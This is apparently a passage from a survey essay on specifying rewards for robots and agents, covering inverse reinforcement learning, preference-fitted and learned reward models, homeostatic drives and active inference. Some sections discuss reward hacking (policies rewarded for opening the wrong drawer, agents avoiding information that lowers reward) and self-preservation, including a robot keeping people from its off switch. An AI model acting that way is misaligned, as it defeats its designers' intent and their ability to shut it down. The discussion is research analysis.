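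The designer didn't have to choose the plate penalty, which makes the reward easier to specify. But the penalty depends on the cost of a step, which the designer set. If that cost were 0.2, the same demonstrations would give a plate penalty of 4.2. The designer also chose to let the reward depend on plates.

The gain in sample efficiency is less clear. Step 3 is a reinforcement learning problem, and the program may have to solve it again each time it revises the reward. Demonstrations give an agent a good starting policy, but the agent can get that by copying them, without inferring any reward.

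### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the long route also passes a window. A bonus of 3.2 for passing the window, with no penalty for plates, explains the demonstrations exactly as well as the plate penalty. If someone moves the plates to the long route, a robot with the plate penalty will switch to the short route, while a robot with the window bonus will stay on the long one and break plates.

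Some of the ambiguity is usually harmless. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so demonstrations can't show whether the demonstrator's reward contains one. The window bonus is a problem because it leads to different behaviour in a new situation.

The same difficulty arises with Byrnes's distinction between penalising theft and penalising getting caught. A demonstrator who never steals might value honesty or might fear punishment. These two kinds of demonstrator would behave differently only when sure that nobody is watching, and people rarely record demonstrations then.

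Behaviour also depends on what people believe. A demonstrator who doesn't know that the short route breaks plates will take it, and the program will infer that the demonstrator doesn't mind breaking plates. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also assume that the demonstrator prefers low returns, the formula gives the same probabilities, so no number of demonstrations can rule out the reversed version. The designer therefore has to assume something about how rational and well informed people are.

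The best reply is that designers can collect more varied evidence, including other kinds of feedback. A few demonstrations with the plates in other places would distinguish the plate penalty from the window bonus. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) fit one reward to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. A stop shows that something was unacceptable but not what would have been better, while a demonstration shows a good action but gives little information about situations the expert never enters. In their tests, rewards fitted to several kinds of feedback outperformed rewards fitted to one kind, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

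However, each kind of feedback needs its own formula for how people's responses depend on their values. For demonstrations, Baur and colleagues assume that the expert chooses actions according to the best return that could follow each one. An expert with false beliefs about where actions lead violates that assumption, and adding ratings or stops does not correct the mismatch.

Even a correctly inferred reward may be the wrong one for a robot. Someone who makes coffee every morning shows that they like coffee. A robot that adopted their reward would try to get coffee for itself, when it should make coffee for them. The designer still has to specify how the robot's reward should depend on the person's, which is close to Byrnes's original question about what reward would make a powerful agent care about people.

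### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Comparing two attempts is usually easier than demonstrating a task, especially if the agent's body is very different from a person's. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which follows a 2017 method. The agent makes some attempts, which are random at first. A person watches pairs of short clips of these attempts and picks the better one in each pair. A program fits a reward to these choices, the agent trains on it, and the cycle repeats with new clips.

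The fitting uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^G(A) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B))

G(A) and G(B) are the total rewards of the two clips. Suppose the current reward function gives a careful attempt a total of 2 and a hasty one a total of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers the careful attempt is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If people prefer it 90% of the time, training widens the gap between the totals from 1 to about 2.2, which raises the predicted chance to 90%. Totals of 102.2 and 100 would fit equally well, because the formula depends only on the difference.

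A person who compares clips sees the outcome, such as a broken plate, so false beliefs about where a route leads do less harm than they do in a demonstration. But comparisons can only correct what appears in the clips. The agent must also keep practising while people judge, and each answer provides at most one bit of information. However, the fitted reward can score every step, so the agent can learn before its first success.

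Comparisons can also help people who write rewards by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander so that it matched an expert's preferences. Six of them saw a running score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of attempts agrees with another ranking. If there are no ties, it is

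(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a reward that agrees with the expert on 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.8. Agents trained on rewards from the group that saw the score touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group that didn't see it. The difference is large, but the groups were very small. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

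### Comparing outcomes that never happened

Running an agent just to produce clips can be slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, which avoids this by fitting a reward to comparisons of imagined outcomes.

First, two language models discuss the task, one playing a person with a stake in the outcome and the other a facilitator. They agree on a short list of measurable features and a likely range for each. For a pandemic, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. EARS then makes up outcomes by picking random values within the ranges. One outcome might have few critical cases after a long, strict lockdown, and another might have more cases under looser rules. A person or a language model says which is better. EARS chooses the pairs whose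 ranking varies most among the rewards that fit the answers so far. It then gives each feature a weight.

The researchers tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving vehicles on a highway. Each task had two "true" rewards. On the highway, for example, one was for both speed and keeping a safe distance, and the other was for speed alone. The researchers used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare each fitted reward with the true one on 500 attempts.

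For comparison, they asked a language model to write the reward directly. In one version, it received a detailed description that another model had written while looking at the code of the true reward. A person without that code could hardly have written anything so precise. For one of the two true rewards in each task, the language model still failed to produce a well-aligned reward, and the detailed description often gave no better results than no description.

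EARS gave a language model the same descriptions and had it compare outcomes, and the resulting rewards were better aligned in nearly every case. A plausible explanation is that judging which of two outcomes is better is easier than choosing all the weights at once. One exception was a highway reward with a less detailed description.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested EARS with answers calculated from the true reward. This required translating the true reward into the features EARS had chosen, and they fitted the translation to the same 500 attempts they later used for scoring. This may have inflated EARS's results, so the results with a language model's answers are more convincing.

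No human judged the imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible and hard to think about. The researchers also didn't train any agent on the fitted rewards. If the language models leave closed schools off the list of features, more comparisons won't add them. EARS uses none of the experience that other methods need to draft a reward, but the agent still needs as many trials as before to learn from the finished reward.

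### Recognising success from images

A success classifier is a neural network that estimates from a camera image whether a task is complete. The designer labels images of successes and failures, trains the network on them, and rewards the robot when the network classifies an image as a success. This method is useful when success is easy to see but hard to calculate. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of cleanliness, which a program can't compute from the positions of objects.

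The labelled failures have to include the mistakes the robot will make. If none of them shows a gripper holding a cup up in front of the shelf, the classifier may count that as a success. *Physical AI* describes two remedies. HIL-SERL adds new examples when the classifier makes errors, and VICE keeps retraining its classifier to reject the situations the agent reaches.

A classifier replaces the rule for success but leaves the reward sparse, so finding the first success takes as long as before. The classifier's errors can slow learning further. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared learned rewards on three simulated robot tasks. Agents learned much more slowly from a network that predicted success or failure than from the true signal. They learned almost as fast as with the true signal from a network that scored the attempt's progress from 1 to 5.

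### General reward models for robots

Until recently, most learned rewards covered one task on one robot. By late 2026, researchers had built many models that use a video and a written instruction to score an attempt at a task, often one that was not in the model's training data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 114 methods.

RoboReward is one such model. Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so its developers made failures out of them. They cut videos short or gave them the wrong instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They then used the model's scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, and compared the results with rewards from a person and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics:

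| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure is a success rate over only 20 attempts, but the differences are large. Training lasted 6,000 steps with each of the three rewards, so agents learned less from the same amount of experience when the reward was less accurate.

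Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' *Robometer* (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings, including many failures. The model learns to estimate progress in successful attempts and to predict which of two attempts is better. These comparisons let it learn from failures that nobody has scored. Training a real robot's pretrained policy on the model's rewards raised its success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. RoboReward reached 55% on the same task.

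*Robometer* also measured sample efficiency directly. On two simulated tasks, agents learned two to four times as efficiently from a version of its reward model as from a sparse reward. This is good evidence that a learned reward can reduce the experience an agent needs, although that version had already trained on more than 3,600 recordings from the same family of simulated tasks.

### Progress that only looks like progress

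Many of these models are trained to estimate progress from elapsed time. In a successful ten-second demonstration, the picture at four seconds is labelled 0.4. These labels take no extra work to produce, but the model can learn to treat a later picture or a moving arm as a sign of progress. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models often predict rising progress when the robot has stalled or dropped the object.

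*Yuheng* presents a model that estimates progress without using time as a label. A person or a program picks several pictures from one demonstration and gives each a progress value. The model estimates how well a new picture matches each of them, then averages their values, giving closer matches more weight. If the pictures have values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and their weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.45. The larger version's average error was about half that of earlier specialised models. It also beat GPT-6 Astra, after training on only 16,321 recordings.

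The method also leaves the designer to decide how much of the task each step counts for, just as they would choose the weights in a hand-written reward. For example, an instruction to close a drawer doesn't specify whether touching the handle counts as 20% of the task or 60%.

For their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or to filter training data. But their moment-by-moment scores were more closely tied to how far along the attempt was than to the actual state of the task. None of the models signalled when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the attempt.

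### People judge what they can see

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human evaluators. On simple tasks, such as picking up an object, the models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72–77% of the time. On tasks with tools, agreement was only 52–62%, and guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

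Tian and colleagues blame the models' errors on a shortage of recorded failures. When they showed one model videos of failures with examples of how to score them, its accuracy rose by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. They answer the objection that the models lack information about force, touch and sound by noting that people judged the same behaviour well without it.

This answer works for visible mistakes like the knocked bowl. But the study used human judgements as its standard, so a fault that no evaluator noticed counted as good behaviour. More failure videos would not have shown that the robot scratching a patient's arm was pressing with over 3 kilonewtons. A force sensor and a hand-written limit would be more useful for catching that kind of fault than more comparisons.

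### Training a new agent on a fitted reward

An agent that trained alongside a fitted reward may behave well even if the reward is poor. To test the reward itself, McKinney and colleagues froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They used simulated preferences in simple environments, where they knew the true reward.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run as fast as possible. Giving the first agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its running, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. The researchers suspect that the first agent became skilled so quickly that most of the comparisons were between good attempts, so the reward contained little information about how to get from bad running to good, which the new agents needed.

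In another experiment, the first agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. It rarely visited the other room, so the fitted reward there was close to arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some new agents went there and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five separately fitted rewards solved the problem in this small environment, because the rewards' errors were less likely to coincide.

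This criticism applies only partly to later models. RoboReward and Robometer have been used, with their weights frozen, to train policies that played no part in the reward models' own training. In the *RoboReward* study's simulations, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

However, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that overall accuracy can hide. They trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often they opened the upper drawer instead. Before training, the robots succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

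| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True result from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who checked only the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer had worked. But the reward model scores a success above an attempt that opens the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but that figure is higher because most failures accomplish almost nothing and are easy to recognise.

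Both outcomes increase because both score well above average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. In a simple model of training, each outcome's new share is proportional to

old share × e^(score/β)

where a smaller β means stronger training. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30% and wrong drawers to about 23%. Training doesn't need to favour the wrong drawer over the right one. It only has to favour both over doing nothing.

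The effect carried over to a real robot, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that several reward models credit robots for moving the wrong object, even in simple scenes.

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that developers can run before training. They collect attempts from the untrained policy, label the wrong-object failures, and check whether these failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The test predicted the direction correctly in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. The test requires 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

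They also fixed this with a program that, after each simulated attempt, puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started. Robometer then scores the new pictures, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. With this fix, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. But it requires a simulator that can move the objects back, and it would not stop a robot from breaking the correct drawer by opening it too hard.

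## Rewards generated inside the agent: needs, drives and preferred states

A learned reward model scores what a camera shows. Animals also learn from their own condition, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Several researchers want artificial agents to have rewards that depend on their internal state in this way. They hope that an agent with its own needs could learn many behaviours without a hand-written reward for each, and perhaps come to look after people.

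### Reward as a fall in need

The version with the clearest mathematics is homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward. Their agent has a set point for each internal quantity and a drive, D, which measures how far the agent is from its set points. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

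reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 100, its drive is the squared distance from 100, and a meal adds 20 units.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| 95 | 115 | 25 | 225 | −200 |

The meal earns a positive reward at any level below 90 and a negative one above it, so the agent stops eating when it has had enough. An agent with a fixed reward per meal would have no reason to stop. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an experiment by other researchers in which a simple reward for capturing food failed to produce agents that kept their internal state stable.

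Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent with the highest possible return stays as close to its set points as it can, provided it discounts later rewards. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it does best by keeping every later drive low. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return depends only on the agent's starting and final states. The agent could then starve for most of a trial without reducing its return, as long as it ate before the end. With γ = 0.9, the meal that adds 800 to the return now would add only 279 if the agent waited ten steps, so the agent has a reason to eat soon.

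This sum looks much like potential-based shaping, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) also mentions. But homeostatic rewards don't fully cancel out as shaping bonuses do, and the agent tries to minimise what remains.

An agent with this reward can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a cue each day and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response. Warming up early kept it closer to its set point over the following day.

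In other simulations that Yoshida and colleagues review, agents whose only goal was to regulate their internal state learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food. So a homeostatic reward can produce behaviour that nobody wrote a reward for, though it may not be the behaviour the designer wants.

### What the set point leaves open

A kitchen robot with an energy drive will learn to keep itself charged, but it has no reason to put cups on shelves. The designer could treat the number of misplaced cups as another internal quantity, with a set point of 0. But this is the same as hand-writing a penalty for misplaced cups, and the robot could reduce the penalty by throwing the cups away.

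The set point helps in one respect: once every cup is on the shelf, the robot gains nothing by finding more, unlike the agent that earns 1 for every pebble. But a designer can also cap an ordinary reward. Even with a limited target, the robot might stand guard to stop anyone from taking a cup down, because every future deviation lowers its return. The reward for each step that a cup stays on the shelf had the same fault.

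Internal measurements can also be wrong. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates its benefit from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. When a second key sent water straight to the stomach through a tube, the animals showed no interest in it, even though it would have relieved their thirst. Taste is therefore a proxy for nourishment, and food can score well on it without being good for the animal. To model very fatty or sugary food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T that doesn't depend on need:

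reward = D(before) − D(after) + T

With a T of 250, eating at an energy level of 95 gives a reward of 50 instead of -200. In their simulation, agents with access to such food ate more in total and settled above their set point. If overeating works this way in people, then even hunger, which evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, is a misspecified reward where sweets are plentiful.

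Keramati and Gutkin regard the set points and the shape of the drive as tuned by evolution. Animals inherit the result of that search, which took place over earlier generations. An engineer would have to search for suitable values, and this could take a long time. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward in their small food-and-water grid took at least 243 million steps.

### Several needs at once

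An agent with several needs has to weigh them against each other. In Keramati and Gutkin's general formula, the drive is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is an internal level and each h* is its set point. The modeller chooses n and m. With n = 4 and m = 2, a strong need reduces the reward for meeting a weaker one. Suppose a meal brings an agent's energy from 10 units below its set point to 5 below. If the agent isn't thirsty, the reward is 100 − 25 = 75. If its water level is also 20 units too low, the reward for the same meal is only about 12. Similarly, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals.

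*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent should combine its needs into one number. The simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell slightly at every step. The agent had a single lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn.

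One version of the agent had a single neural network that learned from the combined drive. The modular version had four smaller networks, one for each need, with about as many parameters in total as the single network. Each smaller network learned from its own reward and scored every action, and the agent took the action with the highest total score.

The single learner did better the longer it spent exploring at random at the start. The modular agent hardly needed this phase. It did as well as the best single learners or better when only 1% of its actions were random from almost the first step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others, because when thirst determines where the agent goes, the network for hunger learns about places that hunger would not have led the agent to.

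Another test fixed one of the internal levels at 20 halfway through training, so the agent could no longer change it. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

However, the formula for the combined drive may explain much of this failure. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2. With these values, moving a level from 2 units away from its set point to 1 unit away earns a reward of 3 if all the other levels are at their set points. If one of the others is stuck 15 units away, the same improvement earns about 0.03. The stuck level therefore greatly reduced the single learner's rewards for meeting its other needs, but didn't affect the modular agent's separate rewards. Adding up the squared distances would have avoided the problem without splitting the agent into modules.

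Adding up scores from separate networks has its own weakness, because each network estimates the value of an action as if its scores alone would determine every later action. A hungry and thirsty agent might therefore head for a place between food and water, where one network's estimate assumes the agent will then turn left and the other's assumes it will turn right. The error probably did little harm in this experiment, because the low discount factor of 0.5 gave very little weight to rewards more than a few steps away.

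A later paper from the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped well with changing environments and with a growing number of needs. This supports keeping rewards separate, but it applies to external rewards too. For example, an agent rewarded for both speed and care could have a separate network for each.

### Making one agent's need depend on another's

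None of these agents has any reason to help another. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) looks for the smallest change that would give them one. Its simplest world, modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys, has two agents, only one of which can reach food. That agent can eat the food or pass it to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

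The researchers compared four versions of the agent with the food. The first cared only about its own energy. The second could also observe its partner's energy. The third couldn't observe it, but its own drive included half of its partner's:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth had both the observation and the coupling. Each version had 20 training runs. The first two rarely passed food, and their trials stayed short. The two coupled versions learned to share and kept both agents alive. The third passed food often, whether or not its partner was hungry, while the fourth passed it more selectively.

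They then removed direct access to the partner's state. Each agent instead had an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoding to its partner's. The test took place in a row of five squares, where the agent had to fetch the food and carry it to its partner. These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents survived:

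| What the agent did with its estimate of the partner's energy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only observed it | 342 | 295 |
| Added it to its own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The difference between observing and coupling is large. The difference between the two coupled versions with a trained decoder is less certain, because their margins of error overlap. It is also unclear why coupling helped so much with an untrained decoder, whose estimates were essentially arbitrary. Yoshida and Man had not expected this result and call for further experiments.

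The experiments show that knowing about another's need doesn't by itself make an agent meet it. They are weaker evidence that care can emerge from an agent's own needs, because the researchers wrote the care into the reward. Someone also has to decide whether a weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive makes the agent generous enough. In the row of squares, a helping of food raises energy by 0.1, and the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the agent with the food is 0.4 below its set point, eating cuts its own drive by 0.07. Feeding a partner who is 0.7 below would cut the partner's drive by 0.13, but only half of that counts, so the agent does better, for the moment, by eating. Sharing becomes the better immediate choice only if the partner is more than 0.75 below.

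The decoder works because both agents produce their expressions in exactly the same way. A robot with a battery has no experience of its own to help it understand a patient's face. And if a robot's reward depends on how people look, the robot gets the same reward for making them look well whether or not they are well.

### Whether vulnerability leads to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that an agent's situation could lead it to care about others, so that less of this care has to be built in. To survive for long among other agents, it must understand what the others need and what they can do together. Helping them can then expand what the agent can reliably influence, which gives it a reason to care how they fare.

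One of Yoshida and Man's worlds contains some of these conditions. Two agents move freely over a flat field and collect food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and it dies at −1 unless the other feeds it. Random accidents also drop an agent's energy straight to −0.7, which leaves it about 300 steps to live. Either agent could therefore come to depend on the other, but agents without the coupling never learned to help, even over 20 million steps of training.

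This is weak evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough. An agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so one that helped its partner in the hope of being helped later would typically wait that long to benefit. At the discount factor of 0.99, a reward 2,000 steps away is worth about two billionths of an immediate one. Even a selfish agent that predicted the future perfectly would have had almost no reason to help. A fairer test would need more frequent accidents or agents that discount future rewards much less.

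A deeper problem is that this kind of care depends on how useful the person is to the robot. A robot may have good reason to look after the engineer who repairs it, but a frail patient can do little for it in return. The people who most need care are often the least able to help their carer. The robot may therefore not care for people who don't benefit it, unless helping is a goal in itself, as it is when the designer couples the drives.

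A vulnerable agent also has to survive while it is still learning how. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit either way at each step. Each step away from the set point brought a negative reward, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials the agent never got more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 such agents, followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest distance was 61. An agent can therefore learn to avoid fatal levels without ever reaching one, which would be valuable for a robot that can't survive its mistakes. However, the danger in this simulation grew one unit at a time, and a robot at the top of a staircase would get no such gradual warning.

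An agent's self-preservation can endanger people. AI safety researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes traces this tendency to preferences about the distant future, since options that an agent secures now have time to become useful. A mortal agent would have survival as a goal from the start, while an ordinary agent would first have to work out that survival is useful.

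The homeostatic formula alone doesn't create this goal. Suppose a robot's battery alternates between 100%, its set point, and 99%. Under the squared-distance drive, using power earns −1 and recharging earns 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 a full robot can expect a return of

−1 + 0.99 − 0.99² + … ≈ −0.50

A robot that is switched off gets a reward of 0, which is slightly better for the full robot than staying on. To make it value survival, the designer has to assign a large drive to death and decide whether being switched off counts as death. If it does, the robot gains by keeping people away from the switch. If it doesn't, the robot has to distinguish a safe shutdown from a fatal one, and it may still resist when it can't tell which it faces.

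Strong needs could also weaken an agent's motive to care for others. If a care robot's drives were coupled in the way that lets strong thirst reduce the reward for eating, it would get much less reward for helping its patient when its own battery was nearly flat.

Byrnes doubts that a body matters much for intelligence. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If hormones or some other feature of bodies turned out to be important, Byrnes expects that programmers could simulate it. Christov-Moore and colleagues focus on having something to lose, which a simulated body might also provide, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

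### Byrnes's account of the brain

Byrnes also looks to biology, but mainly for a reward that would make a powerful agent care about people. On this account, the brain has a part that learns and a part that steers. The cortex and some other areas learn almost everything from scratch during a person's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain evolved circuits that supply the reward, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to these innate drives.

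Byrnes gives several reasons for this. One is that an artificial agent whose reward is always 0 acts at random forever and never starts to fight for justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and social behaviour. But Byrnes acknowledges that many scientists, including evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. If the cortex has built-in knowledge about other people, an engineer who copied only the drives might not get human motives.

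Byrnes's proposal is most distinctive in what it allows a reward to depend on. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Almost all rewards that researchers use are behaviorist. This includes a reward based on a robot's battery level, because although the battery is inside the robot, the reward doesn't depend on what the robot knows or intends. Curiosity is an exception, because the reward depends on what the agent could predict.

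Byrnes thinks that human social drives also respond to thoughts. *Reward Function Design* illustrates the idea with a spider. If fear depended only on seeing the spider, people could end it by closing their eyes, and they would soon learn to do so. Instead, the fear continues for as long as they believe the spider is nearby. Compassion for someone who is absent could work in a similar way:

1. Inborn circuits respond to simple signs that a person is present, such as a face or a voice.
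2. While the person is there, a detector in the brain learns which of the brain's own patterns of activity go with that person being happy or suffering.
3. When the person leaves, the detector stops learning but keeps working.
4. If a later thought matches the pattern for suffering, the reward falls.

Without the pause in step 3, the detector would learn that thoughts about absent friends never come with a face or a voice, and it would stop responding to them. The pause therefore lets someone feel bad about harming a friend who will never find out. Similarly, a kitchen robot with such a reward could lose reward for believing that it had chipped a cup, even if the chip faced the wall and no camera could see it.

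To build this, a designer would have to find the pattern that means "chipped" or "suffering" in a network that formed its own concepts. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* warns that a model like the brain's could have millions of unlabelled entries and would keep changing as it learned. Evolution avoided this problem with the inborn circuits, since a face detector, for example, doesn't need access to thoughts. Robots don't have these circuits yet.

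Penalising thoughts may also change the thoughts more than the behaviour, as the accidental penalty on written reasoning did at Google. A robot that loses reward for knowing that a cup is chipped could learn not to inspect its cups. People do much the same when they avoid reading about a famine. Pausing the detector's learning keeps the detector accurate, but it doesn't stop the agent from avoiding the information.

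The agent may also end up not wanting what its reward favours. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their innate reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which Byrnes describes as essentially editing their own reward function. This is admirable in people, but in an AI system it would mean that the designer could no longer infer the agent's aims from the reward.

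*Reward Function Design* also describes a dilemma about how long to train. More training fits an agent's motives more closely to its reward, including any errors in it, so an agent rewarded for human approval might learn to extract approval by force. If training stops early, the agent's motives depend on the order in which it happened to learn things. Byrnes offers no solution. He expects that even a good design would need the strengths of its drives tuned by trial and error, and warns that an agent that passed its tests might turn out to be compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to people.

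Byrnes takes human kindness as proof that suitable rewards exist, although nobody yet knows what code would implement one safely. The proof is limited because the drives that produce kindness have also produced cruelty and war, and because they developed in creatures of roughly equal strength who had to live together. Nobody has seen how these drives work in an agent far more powerful than everyone around it.

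### Preferences as probabilities

Active inference replaces the reward with a probability distribution that gives preferred states a high probability. Keramati and Gutkin point out that a homeostatic drive can be interpreted as surprise, the negative logarithm of a state's probability under such a distribution. A drive equal to the squared distance from the set point then corresponds to a bell curve centred on that point. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, the preferred distribution gave high energy a probability of 95% and low energy 5%, which gives drives of about 0.05 and 3.

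An active inference agent scores each plan u by its expected free energy. In de Vries's version, where the preferences are about future states, this is

G(u) = E[log q(x|u) − log p(x)] + E[H(y|x)]

Here x is a state that the plan may lead to, q(x|u) is the agent's prediction of how likely that state is, and p(x) is its preferred probability. The first part is the risk, which measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. In the second part, y is what the agent will observe and H is the uncertainty in that observation once the state is given. This part is the ambiguity, and it is high for plans that leave the agent unable to tell what happened. A lower total is better. (Other accounts of active inference often define the preferences over observations, and de Vries adds two further terms, one for departures from what the agent has learned to expect and one for habits.)

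Suppose the kitchen robot can acceptably put the cup either in a high cupboard or on an open shelf. The cupboard plan succeeds 90% of the time, but the robot can't see inside, so its camera reading is right only half the time. The open-shelf plan succeeds 80% of the time, and the camera reading is right 95% of the time. The table uses natural logarithms and two possible values for the robot's preferred probability of success.

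| Preferred chance of success | Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | cupboard | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | open shelf | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 99.9% | cupboard | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| 99.9% | open shelf | 0.88 | 0.20 | 1.08 |

If the robot's preferred distribution gives success a probability of 90%, the robot chooses the open shelf, where it is less likely to succeed but can see the result. If that probability is raised to 99.9%, it chooses the cupboard. The designer still has the problem of choosing weights, because the shape of the distribution determines how much chance of success the robot will give up for information.

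The numbers can also mean something the designer didn't intend. Under the 90% preference, a plan that always succeeded would have a risk of 0.11, which is worse than the cupboard's 0, because the distribution specifies that the cup should be missing one time in ten. Someone who entered 90% to mean "I care about this a lot" would get a robot that penalizes perfect reliability.

De Vries argues that this approach suits physical agents partly because exploration comes from the same formula as the pursuit of goals. A robot footballer that has lost sight of the ball, for example, moves to get a better view before it tries to score. De Vries acknowledges that reinforcement learning agents can also represent uncertainty and explore, but says that designers often have to add these abilities separately.

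The other reason concerns how the agent calculates. De Vries proposes splitting its model into many small parts, each connected to only a few others. When a sensor reading changes, the neighbouring parts update first and the rest can wait. If a decision is due, the robot acts on its current beliefs, and if its battery is low, it makes fewer and less accurate updates. This would help with the delays and missing data that physical robots face. But the advantage comes from the way of calculating, so an engineer could use the same method to track the ball and still reward the robot for scoring.

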